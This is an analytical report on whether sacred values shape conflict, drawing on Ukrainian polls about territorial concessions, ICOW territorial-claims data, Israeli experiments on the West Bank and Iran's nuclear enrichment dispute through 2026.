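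Dill and colleagues call this categorical resistance. That fairly describes the average answer, but where land is concerned it may apply to a minority of people. When neither strategy led to a Russian-controlled government, 65% chose to keep all the territory, down from 72% in 2022. Someone choosing at random would do so half the time, so if some people always insisted on full territory and everyone else was indifferent, those who insisted would be about 30% of the population, down from 44%.

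Other polls found that a similar share of Ukrainians oppose any concession. According to 24 Kanal, an October 2026 poll by the firm Rating Group found that a third rejected any territorial concession, while 56% would accept some in return for lasting peace with firm guarantees, including weapons and money for the army. In a KIIS survey covered by bne IntelliNews' *Majority of Ukrainians back peace deal with territorial concessions if framed positively* (2026), 61% backed a deal with concessions that also brought EU membership by 2027, security guarantees and reconstruction. These totals show no sign of a backfire effect, but they could hide one if such deals angered a minority while most people approved.

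Diplomacy may shift opinion too. Alexseev and Dembitskyi (2025) found that support for partial concessions rose significantly around the American, Russian and European summits of August 2025, especially for deals with NATO-style guarantees.

A Ukrainian president could not act on such polls alone, because the constitution requires a national referendum on any change to the country's territory. In the Rating Group survey, 68% wanted a referendum to decide if peace came to depend on territory, while 17% would leave the decision to the president and 9% to parliament. The third who reject every concession could not win such a vote by themselves, but they could if enough other voters distrusted the guarantees.

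## Do disputes over symbolically valued territory bring more and longer wars?

Political scientists have compared hundreds of disputes from the past two centuries. Disputes over land with symbolic value, as a homeland, holy place or national emblem, turn violent more often, but they also produce more peaceful agreements. The evidence that they last longer is weaker, and it is hard to tell how much of the violence the symbolic value itself causes.

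### Counting claims and scoring the land

Much of this work uses data from the Issue Correlates of War project (ICOW), which the political scientist Paul Hensel runs at the University of North Texas. The data contain 843 territorial claims, according to *The Issue Correlates of War Territorial Claims Data, 1816-2001* by Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay. A claim exists when two governments explicitly claim sovereignty over the same specific piece of land. A demand for better treatment of a minority doesn't count, nor does a demand for "a route to the sea" that names no place. The claim must come from officials who can make foreign policy, though they may make it in secret. It ends when the government stops pursuing it, even if people in the area keep pressing it.

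ICOW scores the land on six indicators:

| Material value | Symbolic value |
|---|---|
| It may contain valuable natural resources | A claimant considers it homeland, not a colony |
| Its location is strategic | A claimant has an ethnic, religious or similar tie to it |
| People live there | A claimant has governed it within the past 200 years |

The land gets one point per indicator for each of the two claimants, so it can score up to 6 for material value and up to 6 for symbolic value.

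Land with a high symbolic score isn't necessarily a sacred stake, because the score records whether a government considers the land part of its homeland, not whether it would refuse any offer for it. Some of the indicators also apply to most claims in the data. In 77% of claims the challenger regards the land as homeland, and in 97% the state holding the land has governed it within the past two centuries. Identity ties are less common, at about 35% for challengers and 37% for holders.

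A dispute is militarized if one state threatens, displays or uses military force against the other. It is fatal if at least one person dies, and the usual threshold for a war is 1,000 battle deaths. ICOW's researchers checked each militarized dispute between two claimants and counted it only if one of them was trying to change who controlled the land.

### Which claims become militarized?

Claims to more valuable land become militarized much more often. The table groups claims by their total score. The last column, calculated from the ICOW figures, shows the share of militarized claims that led to deaths.

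| Total score | Claims | Militarized | Fatal | Fatal, among militarized claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–12 | 402 | 53% | 40% | 74% |
| 5–7 | 356 | 35% | 19% | 54% |
| 1–4 | 85 | 18% | 7% | 40% |

These totals mix both kinds of value. Any claim that scores 8 or more must have at least 2 points of each, so the table can't show which kind matters.

Hensel and Mitchell (2005), in *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims*, examined 191 territorial claims in the Americas and Western Europe between 1816 and 2001. They found that claims with high symbolic value were significantly more likely to lead to militarized disputes.

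Shelef studied land that states had lost. In *Unequal Ground* (2015), he argued that calling land a homeland raises its value and makes sovereignty over it seem imperative. He found that violent international conflict was significantly more likely when people believed that land across a new border belonged to their homeland. Conflict was less likely when a state lost land outside its homeland, according to his summary for Good Authority. This comparison helps rule out the possibility that losing any land leads to conflict, whatever people think of it.

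Ethnic ties seem to matter less for whether states make a claim in the first place. Abramson and Carter, in *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes*, found more territorial claims in places where borders had often moved. They also measured shared ethnicity between pairs of states in four ways, including whether the same group was in power in one state but not the other. None of the four had a significant positive effect on claims.

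Old borders count towards symbolic value in the ICOW data, but they may matter for practical reasons too. A government that wants more land has to demand a particular line, and its neighbour may worry that every concession will lead to a new demand. An old border gives both sides an obvious place to stop. A state might therefore revive a historical claim without feeling strongly about the land.

Material value doesn't reliably predict claims either. Lee, in *Resources and Territorial Claims*, notes research showing that natural resources don't always make claims more likely, and argues that groups inside a country may oppose gaining resource-rich territory because they fear it would make their rivals richer or more powerful.

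### Which disputes become deadly?

Among militarized claims, those over the most valuable land were the most likely to cause deaths, at 74% compared with 40% for the least valuable. The 40% figure comes from only 15 claims, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger. Hensel and Mitchell also found that claims with high symbolic value were significantly more likely to lead to war.

Newer claims have been more symbolic but less often fatal. The average symbolic score rose from 2.9 for claims that began in the nineteenth century to 4.2 for those that began after 1989, while the average material score fell from 3.8 to 3.0. Of the nineteenth-century claims, 23% were fatal, compared with 13% of the newer claims. If symbolic value were the main cause of deaths, the newer claims should have been deadlier.

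But this comparison makes older claims look too dangerous relative to newer ones, because the data end in 2001 and a claim that began in 1995 had only six years in which to become deadly. Frederick and colleagues also mention stronger norms against conquest and closer economic ties as possible reasons for the decline in fatal disputes. Symbolic value could still make a dispute more dangerous even as these changes made all disputes safer.

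The kind of material value may also matter. *Natural Resources and Territorial Conflict* argues that resources that run out and have military uses, such as oil, should cause more conflict than others. The standard ICOW score does not make this distinction and gives one point each to oil under a seabed and fish above it.

The usual explanation for symbolic value's effect is that people will fight harder for their homeland. This is plausible, but researchers had assumed it without systematic evidence, according to *Territorial disputes and individual willingness to fight*, which combines the ICOW data with World Values Survey responses. Leaders might escalate such disputes for other reasons, such as fear of losing office.

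### Why are there more agreements too?

Hensel and Mitchell found that states were much more likely to reach peaceful agreements over land with high symbolic value, although they had expected the opposite. In *Bones of contention*, Hensel, Mitchell and colleagues (2008) compared disputes over territory, rivers and maritime zones and found that states used both force and peaceful methods more often when the issue was more important to them.

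The number of settlement attempts is part of the explanation. The ICOW Project's *The ICOW Territorial Claims Data Set* records 191 claims in the Americas and Western Europe, which led to 205 militarized disputes and 1,004 peaceful attempts at settlement, or about one militarized dispute and five peaceful attempts per claim. A government may try repeatedly to settle a dispute that its citizens care about while ignoring one over an uninhabited rock. It could then sign more agreements over the first even if each attempt was less likely to succeed.

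Suppose an important claim leads to ten rounds of talks, each with a 10% chance of agreement, while an unimportant one leads to two rounds, each with a 25% chance. The important claim then has about a 65% chance of producing at least one agreement, compared with 44% for the other, even though each round is more likely to fail.

An agreement may also just record who won a war. Of the 736 claims that had ended by 2001, 34% ended through negotiations between the two states, and only 9% ended directly in conquest. Counting treaties that confirmed a military result as conquest raises the latter share to 25%. The Versailles conference of 1919, for example, formally settled several claims that armies had already decided. Hensel and Mitchell's result therefore doesn't mean that symbolic value makes governments more willing to compromise.

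*Belief in Territorial Indivisibility and Public Preferences for Dispute Resolution* reports that, in the Japanese experiment about an imaginary island, citizens who believed most strongly that the land was indivisible were much less likely to support negotiations between the two countries. Governments that negotiate over such land may do so against these citizens' wishes, or because the risk of war makes the dispute hard to ignore.

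Newer data could help separate willingness from success. *The Peaceful Resolution of Territorial Disputes dataset, 1945–2015* records each government's proposals for talks, mediation or arbitration, including those the other side turned down. An attempt needs both sides to agree, so these proposals can show what one side wanted even when no attempt followed.

Even so, the result is evidence against treating symbolic value as a sign that a dispute cannot be settled. Many disputes over homelands in the Americas and Western Europe ended in a signed agreement. It is less clear whether this is equally true elsewhere, since nearly half of the claims still active in 2001 were in Asia.

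### Do these disputes last longer?

Territorial disputes in general last a long time. The 191 claims in the Americas and Western Europe lasted a total of 6,052 years, an average of about 32. Some were still unresolved when the data ended, so their full length is greater.

In *The Path to Intractability*, Hassner argues that some territorial disputes persist because, as they mature, people come to see ordinary land much as believers see a holy place, as a whole with clear boundaries and no substitute.

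Hassner thinks people can forecast which young disputes will become entrenched by looking at how people see the land at the start and at the physical obstacles to expanding and settling there. When a state builds towns and roads in the disputed area, it gives its citizens new reasons to think of the area as part of the country. He doesn't think anyone can predict when a dispute will be resolved, because that depends on events unrelated to its entrenchment.

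Old disputes could also be harder to resolve because the easy ones have already ended, even if no dispute becomes harder with age. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, half are easy, with a 10% chance of settlement each year, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. On average, 5.5% of the disputes would end in the first year. After twenty years, about 6 easy disputes and 41 hard ones would remain, and only about 2% of those would end each year.

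If disputes become harder to settle over time, mediators should intervene early, before the land acquires more meaning. Early mediation has no such advantage if the old disputes were hard to settle from the beginning. To tell which is true, researchers would need to track how people on both sides describe the same land over decades.

The best evidence on duration so far, such as Shelef's later study of how homelands change, is about how long territorial claims last rather than how long wars last. A claim can last a century without fighting, as Bolivia's has, so a long dispute doesn't necessarily mean a long war.

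*Chipping Away at the Issues* (2018) examined claims around the world between 1919 and 2001 and found that disputes were much more likely to be fully resolved if the parties had settled some of the issues. Partial settlements were also associated with more peaceful negotiations in the short run, but there was only limited evidence that they reduced conflict in the meantime. Partial deals may build trust, or states may reach them mainly in disputes that were already close to being resolved.

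The evidence on the length of wars themselves comes from civil wars. Fearon found in 2004 that they last unusually long when a minority in an outlying region fights settlers from the country's dominant group. The land often means a great deal to the minority, but Fearon attributed the length of these wars to a commitment problem that would prolong them even if nobody considered the land sacred. A government that promises the region autonomy while it is weak will want to break the promise once it is strong.

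### Separating attachment from self-interest

It is hard to tell from data on disputes why people want a territory, because the same hill may be holy, fertile and militarily useful. In *Contested Ground*, Manekin, Grossman and Mitts (2018) used experiments to separate these motives among Jewish Israelis. In a first survey of 1,963 people, in April 2014, respondents had preferred coercive policies towards the Palestinians even though they acknowledged that conciliatory ones worked better.

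The researchers therefore ran a conjoint experiment, like the Ukrainian one on war strategies, in January 2015 and again in August 2017 with 1,345 people. Each respondent chose between two government policies that differed in their effects on control of the West Bank, terrorist and rocket attacks, the economy, and public budgets. Although a real withdrawal might lead to more attacks, respondents could see one paired with fewer attacks and a growing economy. This let the researchers estimate how much people cared about the land once they had been told about these other effects.

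The table, from the study's *Supplementary Information* (2018), shows by how many percentage points some of the features changed the chance that a respondent chose a policy in 2017. Territorial features are compared with a policy of strengthening Israeli control, and the others with no change.

| Feature of the policy | Right | Centre | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the West Bank but keep East Jerusalem | −25 | −3 | +21 |
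| Leave the West Bank and East Jerusalem | −36 | −19 | +11 |
| Far fewer attacks | +10 | +15 | +15 |
| Far more attacks | −2 | −6 | −36 |
| Severe harm to the economy | −10 | −13 | −11 |

Right-wing voters cared much more about the land than about anything else in the experiment. Voters in the centre hardly minded leaving the West Bank, but strongly disliked leaving East Jerusalem. Security mattered more than territory to centrist voters and to respondents as a whole. Moving from the worst to the best security outcome changed respondents' overall choices by 24 points, compared with 17 for territory.

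Right-wing voters had an estimated 51% chance of choosing a policy that gave up the land when everything else went well, and the same chance of choosing one that strengthened control of it when everything else went badly. On average, then, the land was worth about as much to them as the security, economic and budget outcomes combined, which is a very high value but not an infinite one.

Manekin and Grossman (2017) reported in The Washington Post that about 55% of right-wing respondents would deepen control of the West Bank even if that meant more violence, a badly damaged economy and less money for health and education. They put such people at 30% to 40% of the Jewish public. If the 55% comes from the same kind of calculation as the 51%, it is the average chance that a right-wing respondent would choose such a policy over a randomly drawn alternative, not the share who would choose it every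 time.

In 2017, respondents were asked more directly how much damage from European sanctions would persuade them to support concessions. Among right-wing voters, 74% said they would never support concessions, compared with 35% in the centre and 10% on the left. These answers look much more like sacred values than the choices in the experiment do. Some of the 74% may oppose concessions however great the damage. Others may say "never" to a direct question but be more flexible when they have to choose between two imperfect policies, like the students in earlier studies who could think of exceptions to their own absolute rules. Because the question involved a threat, some answers may also reflect defiance.

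Manekin and colleagues conclude that these attitudes leave Israeli leaders little room to negotiate, whichever parties are in government. Voters of Likud, the main right-wing party, gave nearly the same answers as those further right, so a prime minister could not exclude all right-wing ideologues by leaving small parties out of a coalition. The researchers estimate that most voters of a narrow right-wing coalition would oppose a substantial withdrawal even if sanctions did 100% damage. Among voters of a coalition of the right and centre, a majority would support one only if the damage reached 50%.

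People might also refuse concessions because they don't trust the other side. To test this, the researchers described gestures that would strengthen the Palestinian Authority. If the gestures succeeded, there would be about 100 fewer attacks a year, and if they failed, about 30 more. Someone who wanted only to minimise attacks would support them if the chance of success was above 23%. But 40% of right-wing voters and 19% of centrist voters said they would not support the gestures under any circumstances.

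Distrust alone can't explain a refusal that holds even when the question says success is certain, unless the respondent didn't believe that premise. The same doubt applies to the conjoint experiment. The researchers treat any pull the territory has beyond its stated effects on security and money as symbolic, but some respondents may have been thinking of material things that the descriptions left out, such as water, a relative's house in a settlement, or attacks twenty years from now.

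### What causes what?

The Israeli experiment shows that attachment to land can make people refuse a deal, but not that it causes wars. The historical correlations have several other possible explanations.

Governments may give land symbolic meaning because they want it for another reason. Wiegand, in *Enduring Territorial Disputes*, argues that states prolong disputes over seemingly worthless land to gain leverage on other issues, and Henripin's work on China suggests that governments choose which claims to promote. A navy that needs a harbour can more easily justify taking it if the public considers it part of the homeland.

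Homeland claims can look dangerous even if symbolic value has no effect, because governments may be more likely to claim strategic places as homeland. Suppose states fight over 50% of strategic places and 10% of others, regardless of symbolic value. Governments declare 80 of 100 strategic places part of the homeland, but only 20 of 100 others. States would then fight over 42% of the homeland places and 18% of the rest. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing places of equal strategic value, but ICOW records only whether a place is strategic, so a major strait and a minor hill can get the same score.

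War can also create symbolic value. After soldiers die for a ridge that few people had heard of, politicians are reluctant to say that they died for nothing. ICOW records value year by year, but its summary of each claim uses the highest value the land reached. If the comparison of high-value and low-value claims relies on this summary, as seems likely, some of the value may have appeared after the fighting. Longer disputes also have more time to reach a high score and to turn violent.

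Researchers who score the symbolic value of land may introduce a further bias, since they usually know which disputes led to war. A minister's speech about sacred soil is easier to find if the dispute was violent, because historians write more about famous wars than about quiet border disagreements. This is a bigger problem for scoring ties of identity, which requires judgement, than for scoring past rule, which is mostly a matter of record. Researchers could reduce the bias by having people score documents from before the first clash without telling them what happened next.

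Some newer studies give better evidence of cause and effect by starting from events or rules that predate the dispute. *Redemption through Rebellion* (2019) examined ethnic groups divided by international borders. Groups that past border changes had split further faced a higher risk of later civil conflict, and claims to reunite the group seemed to account for much of this effect. The later conflict can't have caused the earlier border change, but a still earlier war might have caused both. The result also concerns civil conflict, so it may not apply to wars between states.

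Kyosuke Kikuta mapped the areas that each state could plausibly have claimed between 1946 and 2024, based on international norms about existing borders, the protection of minorities and rights at sea. He used the map to study whether oil discoveries raise the risk of conflict everywhere, or only where more than one state could make a claim. The map doesn't depend on what governments have said, and it includes potential disputes that never started, which lists of actual claims leave out. But it doesn't measure whether anyone holds the land sacred.

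Shelef points out that most statistical studies of territory and conflict, including his own on homelands, treat homelands as fixed. His later data on how homelands change could help show whether conflict declines before or after people stop seeing the land as part of their homeland. If conflict usually became less likely only afterward, that would be better evidence that the attachment causes conflict. If the fighting usually stopped first, peace may allow a homeland to shrink.

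## Is Iran's nuclear program a sacred stake?

Since 2002 Iran has been in dispute with the United States and other countries over whether it may enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. According to the German broadcaster DW, uranium is enriched to about 3.67% for producing energy and about 90% for a bomb, and Iran has enriched it to as much as 60%. The same machines can produce all three levels, so a country that makes its own reactor fuel has also learned much of what it needs to make a bomb.

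Iranian officials say they will never give up enrichment. They may regard it as sacred, but a government could also say this because it expects the other side to break any deal, wants better terms, or wants to be able to build a bomb.

### Experiments on giving up the programme

*Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) reports a small pilot experiment, conducted online in English with 75 Iranians who passed the link on to people they knew. Eight of them said that Iran shouldn't stop its nuclear program no matter how great the benefits, which is the usual test of a sacred value. Half the participants read about a deal in which Iran would give up the program and the United States would drastically cut its military aid to Israel. The other half read about the same deal with an added payment of $40 billion to Iran from the European Union. Among the eight, those who read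 the version with the payment predicted that Iranians would be angrier about the deal and approve of it less than those who read the version without it. The payment made no difference to the other participants' predictions.

*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) reports two much larger follow-up experiments in Persian. In one, 14% of 1,418 Iranians held nuclear energy sacred. In the other, 13% of 579 held nuclear weapons sacred.

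Each participant in the energy experiment was randomly assigned one of three deals to read. In the basic deal, Iran would give up its nuclear energy programme and surrender its facilities to the United Nations, and Israel would do the same. A second version added $40 billion in UN economic funds for Iran, and the third added a threat of further UN sanctions if Iran refused. The weapons experiment used the same deals but referred to weapons programmes. Participants rated how much they approved of the deal and how angry they thought Iranians would be if the government accepted it.

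The reward and the threat produced similar answers, so Dehghani and colleagues pooled those answers and compared them with answers to the basic deal. The table shows the results for people with sacred values. *t* is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, a measure of how much such differences vary by chance.

| Experiment | People with sacred values | Less approval | More anger |
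|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 pilot | 8 of 75 | *t*(6) = 2.40, *P* = 0.054 | *t*(6) = 6.24, *P* = 0.0008 |
| 2010, energy | 193 of 1,418 | *t*(172) = 1.75, *P* = 0.041 (one-tailed) | *t*(171) = 2.50, *P* = 0.013 |
| 2010, weapons | 75 of 579 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In the energy experiment, people with sacred values also reacted significantly differently from everyone else to the added reward or threat, in both approval (*F*(1, 1338) = 4.93, *P* = 0.027) and anger (*F*(1, 1336) = 8.94, *P* = 0.003).

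The result for anger is fairly solid, but the result for approval is significant only with a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test would give a *P* value of about 0.08. If a third of the people with sacred values read each version, their approval fell by roughly 0.3 standard deviations and the anger they predicted rose by roughly 0.4, which is about as large as the effects among Israelis and Palestinians. The pilot's estimate for anger, 4.65 standard deviations, is implausibly large and unreliable because it rests on only eight people.

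Because the results for rewards and threats were pooled, it is unclear whether money alone would have backfired. Only about 60 people with sacred values read each version of the energy deal, too few to show that rewards and threats have the same effect.

The experiments also don't establish that Iranians treated nuclear energy as sacred and weapons as an ordinary good. Participants did rate energy higher than weapons as a religious duty, as something of national value, and as necessary for Iran to be treated with respect. But the weapons experiment had so few people with sacred values that, by a rough calculation, it had only a little over a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on anger in the energy experiment. When Dehghani and colleagues compared the two experiments directly, the difference in the backfire effect was not significant for anger (*P* = 0.067) or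 for approval (*P* = 0.55).

### Does a committed minority matter?

The researchers recruited people through email lists and advertisements on Iranian websites. In the energy experiment, 83% of the participants were men, 76% had a degree and 44% lived outside Iran. This mix of participants probably made sacred values look rarer than they were. Across the two experiments, 15% of participants living in Iran held the programme sacred, compared with 10% of those abroad. Within Iran, the figure was 18% in rural provinces and 13% in areas such as Tehran.

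The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iranian Nukes* (2010) criticised the pilot, and a Newsweek column about it, for overstating the importance of a fringe. More than twice as many participants as in that fringe thought that Iran should definitely give up the programme, and another 52% would have accepted giving it up for large enough benefits. The Center also objected that the pilot hadn't distinguished nuclear energy from nuclear weapons. It argued that negotiators could still offer incentives to give up weapons if people held only peaceful enrichment sacred.

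The 2010 study, published eleven months later, addressed the second objection. Its results are less reassuring than the Center's argument, because a demand to end all enrichment affects the energy programme, which is where the study found the backfire effect.

Only a minority of participants held Iran's nuclear programme sacred, but they seem to have been closer to the regime than other participants were. They were more religious and more likely to prefer the official flag of the Islamic Republic. A government that relies on such people may care more about their anger than about the average citizen's willingness to trade the programme away.

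### What recent polls found

Two polling teams asked Iranians about the nuclear programme in autumn 2025, a few months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in the Twelve-Day War. *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2025) describes a telephone survey by the University of Maryland. *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 12-Day War* describes an online survey by GAMAAN, a research foundation registered in the Netherlands. GAMAAN ran another survey after a second war, and its director reported the results in *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026).

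| | Gallagher and colleagues | GAMAAN | Maleki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 13 September–13 October 2025 | 24–28 September 2025 | 20–27 June 2026 |
| Method | Calls to randomly chosen landlines | Online, through a tool for avoiding censorship | Online, through three such tools |
| Respondents in Iran | 1,000 | 30,372 | 31,450 |
| Ending enrichment | 75% call a permanent end unacceptable | 47% would stop to prevent another war, 36% disagree | – |
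| Nuclear weapons | 51% want them, 47% don't | 36% want them, 49% don't | 27% want them, 59% don't |

Some of the gap on enrichment comes from differences in the questions. The Maryland team asked about ending enrichment permanently in return for the lifting of sanctions, while GAMAAN asked about stopping enrichment to prevent another war, without saying for how long. Someone could consistently reject the first proposal and accept the second.

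Wording probably can't explain the whole gap, since the two teams also got different answers about weapons within the same few weeks. An Iranian who answers a stranger's phone call may hesitate to criticise one of the government's central policies. GAMAAN's respondents were anonymous, but they had to use software that gets around state censorship, and people who use it may dislike the government more than others do.

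GAMAAN has to weight its sample heavily to match the population. In June 2026, 77% of its respondents were men (compared with 52% of literate Iranians aged 15 and over), 95% lived in urban areas (compared with 80%) and 68% had been to university (compared with 26%). Weighting reduced the effective sample size from 31,450 to 6,211. Weighting by age, sex and education can't correct for political differences between people who match on all three.

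GAMAAN checked its sample against the World Values Survey, which interviewed Iranians face to face in 2020. The answers were similar on the importance of family, friends and work. But 69% of World Values Survey respondents said religion was very important in their lives, compared with only 22% of GAMAAN's. People may have hidden their lack of faith from an interviewer, or GAMAAN may have reached unusually secular people. Some Iranians may also have lost their faith in the six years between the surveys. The gap matters here because religious Iranians were more likely to hold the nuclear programme sacred.

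The Maryland survey offers some evidence that fear doesn't account for all the support it found. Respondents who thought most Iranians were afraid to voice unpopular opinions were more critical of the government in general, yet 60% of them wanted to rebuild or expand the nuclear programme, compared with 84% of all respondents. So support for a nuclear programme is probably widespread, but neither poll shows how many Iranians would refuse every offer to end enrichment.

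### A permanent end or a temporary limit?

The Maryland survey also covered other American demands, each in return for lifting sanctions. One was for limits like those in the 2015 nuclear agreement, which restricted enrichment for a fixed period.

| Demand | Unacceptable | Depends on the rest of the deal | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits like those of 2015, which would expire | 21% | 56% | 21% |
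| End support for groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah | 47% | 34% | 15% |
| Make the 2015-style limits permanent | 57% | 33% | 7% |
| End enrichment permanently | 75% | 20% | 4% |
| Cut the range of missiles from over 2,000 km to 500 km | 83% | 12% | 2% |

Respondents could have said that their answer depended on the rest of the deal, so "unacceptable" looks much like the refusal that researchers use to identify sacred values. But even more respondents rejected limiting missiles than rejected ending enrichment, only months after a war in which Iran had relied on its missiles. Many may have rejected both demands out of concern for their safety.

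Iranians were far more willing to accept limits that expire than permanent ones. This could be because they consider enrichment a sacred right, since a country can suspend a right without surrendering it. They could also want to keep their options open for practical reasons.

Seventy percent also supported joining a regional consortium whose members would share enrichment facilities, check on one another and reject nuclear weapons, though only 27% supported it strongly. The question did not specify whether Iran would keep enriching on its own soil, which Iran and the United States disagreed about in 2025. Iran proposed a consortium in which it would enrich uranium for its neighbours, while the United States proposed one that would supply Iran with fuel if it stopped enriching.

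### From the 2015 agreement to war

The 2015 nuclear agreement allowed Iran to enrich uranium, but for fifteen years only up to 3.67% and with a stockpile of no more than 300 kg. Iran accepted these limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions, and it sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia. President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran later began enriching to 60%.

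When talks resumed in 2025, the United States demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi had answered that Iran would never do so. Other Iranian officials warned that the country could pursue a nuclear weapon. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, while the talks were under way, and the United States then bombed the main nuclear sites.

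By the next round of talks, in February 2026, Iran was insisting on its right to enrich uranium, though it apparently wasn't enriching any. It said it had enriched none since the bombing, according to OPB's *US and Iran hold another round of indirect nuclear talks* (2026), and the American secretary of state agreed that it wasn't enriching at the time. Araghchi called recognition of the right essential to a deal. In Daily Sabah's *Iran vows to continue uranium enrichment, dismisses US threats* (2026), he says Iran would keep enrichment even if that led to war, because "no one has the right to dictate our behavior".

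Iran's negotiators were more flexible than this suggests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing a person who knew the details, reported that Iran offered on 26 February to pause most enrichment for three to five years and then leave it to a regional consortium. Iran might also lock its underground sites under international supervision, but it refused to dismantle them or ship its enriched uranium abroad. Michigan Public (2026) reported that diplomats from Egypt, Turkey and Qatar had suggested a three-year halt in which the most highly enriched uranium would leave the country.

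During the pause, Iran would have kept enriching to 1.5% for medical purposes at a research reactor in Tehran. But DW reports that the reactor makes its cancer medicine with uranium enriched to 20%. If both reports are accurate, Iran may have wanted to keep some enrichment going mainly on principle.

The American position is harder to establish. In Reuters' *US not seeking zero enrichment in talks, Iran's foreign minister says* (2026), Araghchi denies that the United States had asked Iran to stop enriching completely. Less than a week later, OPB reported that Trump wanted Iran to stop enriching completely and to cut back its long-range missiles and its support for armed groups. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

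### The June memorandum and the deadlock since

A ceasefire began on 7 April, and on 17 June the two presidents signed the Islamabad Memorandum, a fourteen-point agreement to end the war, reopen the Strait of Hormuz and negotiate a final settlement within sixty days. According to Small Wars Journal's *Trust, Then Verify Later* (2026), the memorandum provided for Iran's enriched uranium to be diluted inside the country under the supervision of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Dawn's *The ‘Islamabad MoU’ raising hopes for peace in Mideast* (2026) notes that it left most of the nuclear dispute for later, including how to wind down the programme.

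The memorandum was unpopular in Iran. In GAMAAN's survey, which began three days after the signing, 68% said it didn't serve the interests of the Iranian people. The figure was 81% among those who wanted to overthrow the regime and 62% among its most committed supporters. Maleki suggests that some of the supporters saw the memorandum as a compromise with the country that had killed their leader, while opponents feared it would strengthen the regime.

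The ceasefire broke down on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, over which it claimed sovereignty. Enrichment was therefore not the immediate cause, though settling the nuclear dispute might have given both sides more reason to preserve the peace.

By autumn the talks had returned to the same disagreements over enrichment and the uranium stockpile. The Yeshiva World's *TEHRAN DRAWS RED LINE* cites a Reuters report in which a senior Iranian official rejects a large cut in enrichment capacity and calls recognition of the right to enrich a red line. Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal* puts the uranium enriched to near weapons grade at 440 kg, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that in November Iran's security chief repeated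 that none of the enriched uranium would go abroad.

Araghchi was slightly more accommodating. In Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026), he called keeping the uranium in Iran a red line but expected the two sides could find "a fair solution". He also asked for guarantees that Washington was serious. Trump replied that the Iranians wanted a deal, but not one acceptable to him.

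In December the argument turned to international law. Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reported on 5 December that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had recognised Iran's right to enrich under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (*UN chief recognizes Iran’s right to enrich uranium under NPT*, 2026). The next day it reported that Iran's diplomats in Vienna had denied that the treaty limits enrichment to 3% (*Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment*, 2026). They were objecting to a legal ceiling, and Iran might still accept a voluntary one, as it did in 2015 when it agreed to a limit of 3.67%.

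### Which explanation fits best?

Iran seems to treat the right to enrich uranium as the part of its nuclear program closest to a sacred value. The amount of enrichment seems negotiable, and the stockpile seems more like insurance against attack or a broken agreement.

A sacred value would explain why Iran demanded recognition of a right it had stopped exercising, and why it apparently wanted to keep a small amount of enrichment whose medical use was doubtful. It would also explain Araghchi's emphasis on not taking orders. The 2010 experiment supports this reading, but only for a minority of citizens, and it didn't test leaders.

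Iran's official language is weaker evidence of a sacred stake than it seems. Dehghani and colleagues cite Iran's talk of an "inalienable" right as sacred rhetoric, but the phrase comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which refers to its members' inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy. Someone making a purely legal argument might use the same word.

Iran also has good reason to fear broken promises. The United States left the 2015 agreement, and Israel and the United States twice attacked Iran during negotiations. In the Maryland survey, 71% of Iranians were not confident that the United States would keep its side of an agreement, and 72% said a deal must exchange concessions step by step. This fear can explain Iran's refusal to send uranium abroad, because it couldn't easily get the uranium back if the United States restored sanctions or attacked again. Diluting the uranium in Iran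 would be easier to reverse.

Distrust explains the demand for recognition less well, since the United States could withdraw a statement as easily as it withdrew from the 2015 agreement. Distrust also doesn't seem to explain the experimental results, because the backfire effect remained after Dehghani and colleagues adjusted for participants' ratings of whether each deal was meant to mislead Iranians. But a participant could think an offer was sincere and still doubt that a later president would honour it.

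The best evidence that Iran's refusal was a bargaining tactic is that it said "never" in May 2025 but nine months later offered a pause of several years. Gallagher and colleagues suspect that some ordinary Iranians supported nuclear weapons to gain leverage, because 62% of respondents who wanted the weapons were at least open to an agreement like the one of 2015. But bluffing can't easily explain why Iran held to its central demands after the first war, since by February 2026 its leaders knew from experience that a refusal could lead to an attack.

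Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium is most consistent with a wish for deterrence. Iran had little civilian use for uranium enriched to 60%, and its officials hinted in 2025 that it could be made into a weapon. Araghchi denied this in Gulf News' *Iran draws red line on uranium enrichment*, saying that Iran's atomic bomb was "the power to say 'no' to the great powers". In the Maryland surveys, support for building bombs rose from 36% in 2022 to 51% in 2025, as the threat from Israel grew. The share who thought nuclear weapons were against Islam fell from 71% in 2014 to 47%, so the contrast between energy and weapons in the 2010 experiment may be out of date.

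There are two reasons to doubt that deterrence is the whole explanation. GAMAAN found that support for nuclear weapons fell from 36% to 27% after the second war. Iran also agreed in June 2026 to dilute its enriched uranium. A government determined to keep a quick route to a bomb would presumably avoid such an agreement, unless it never expected to carry it out.

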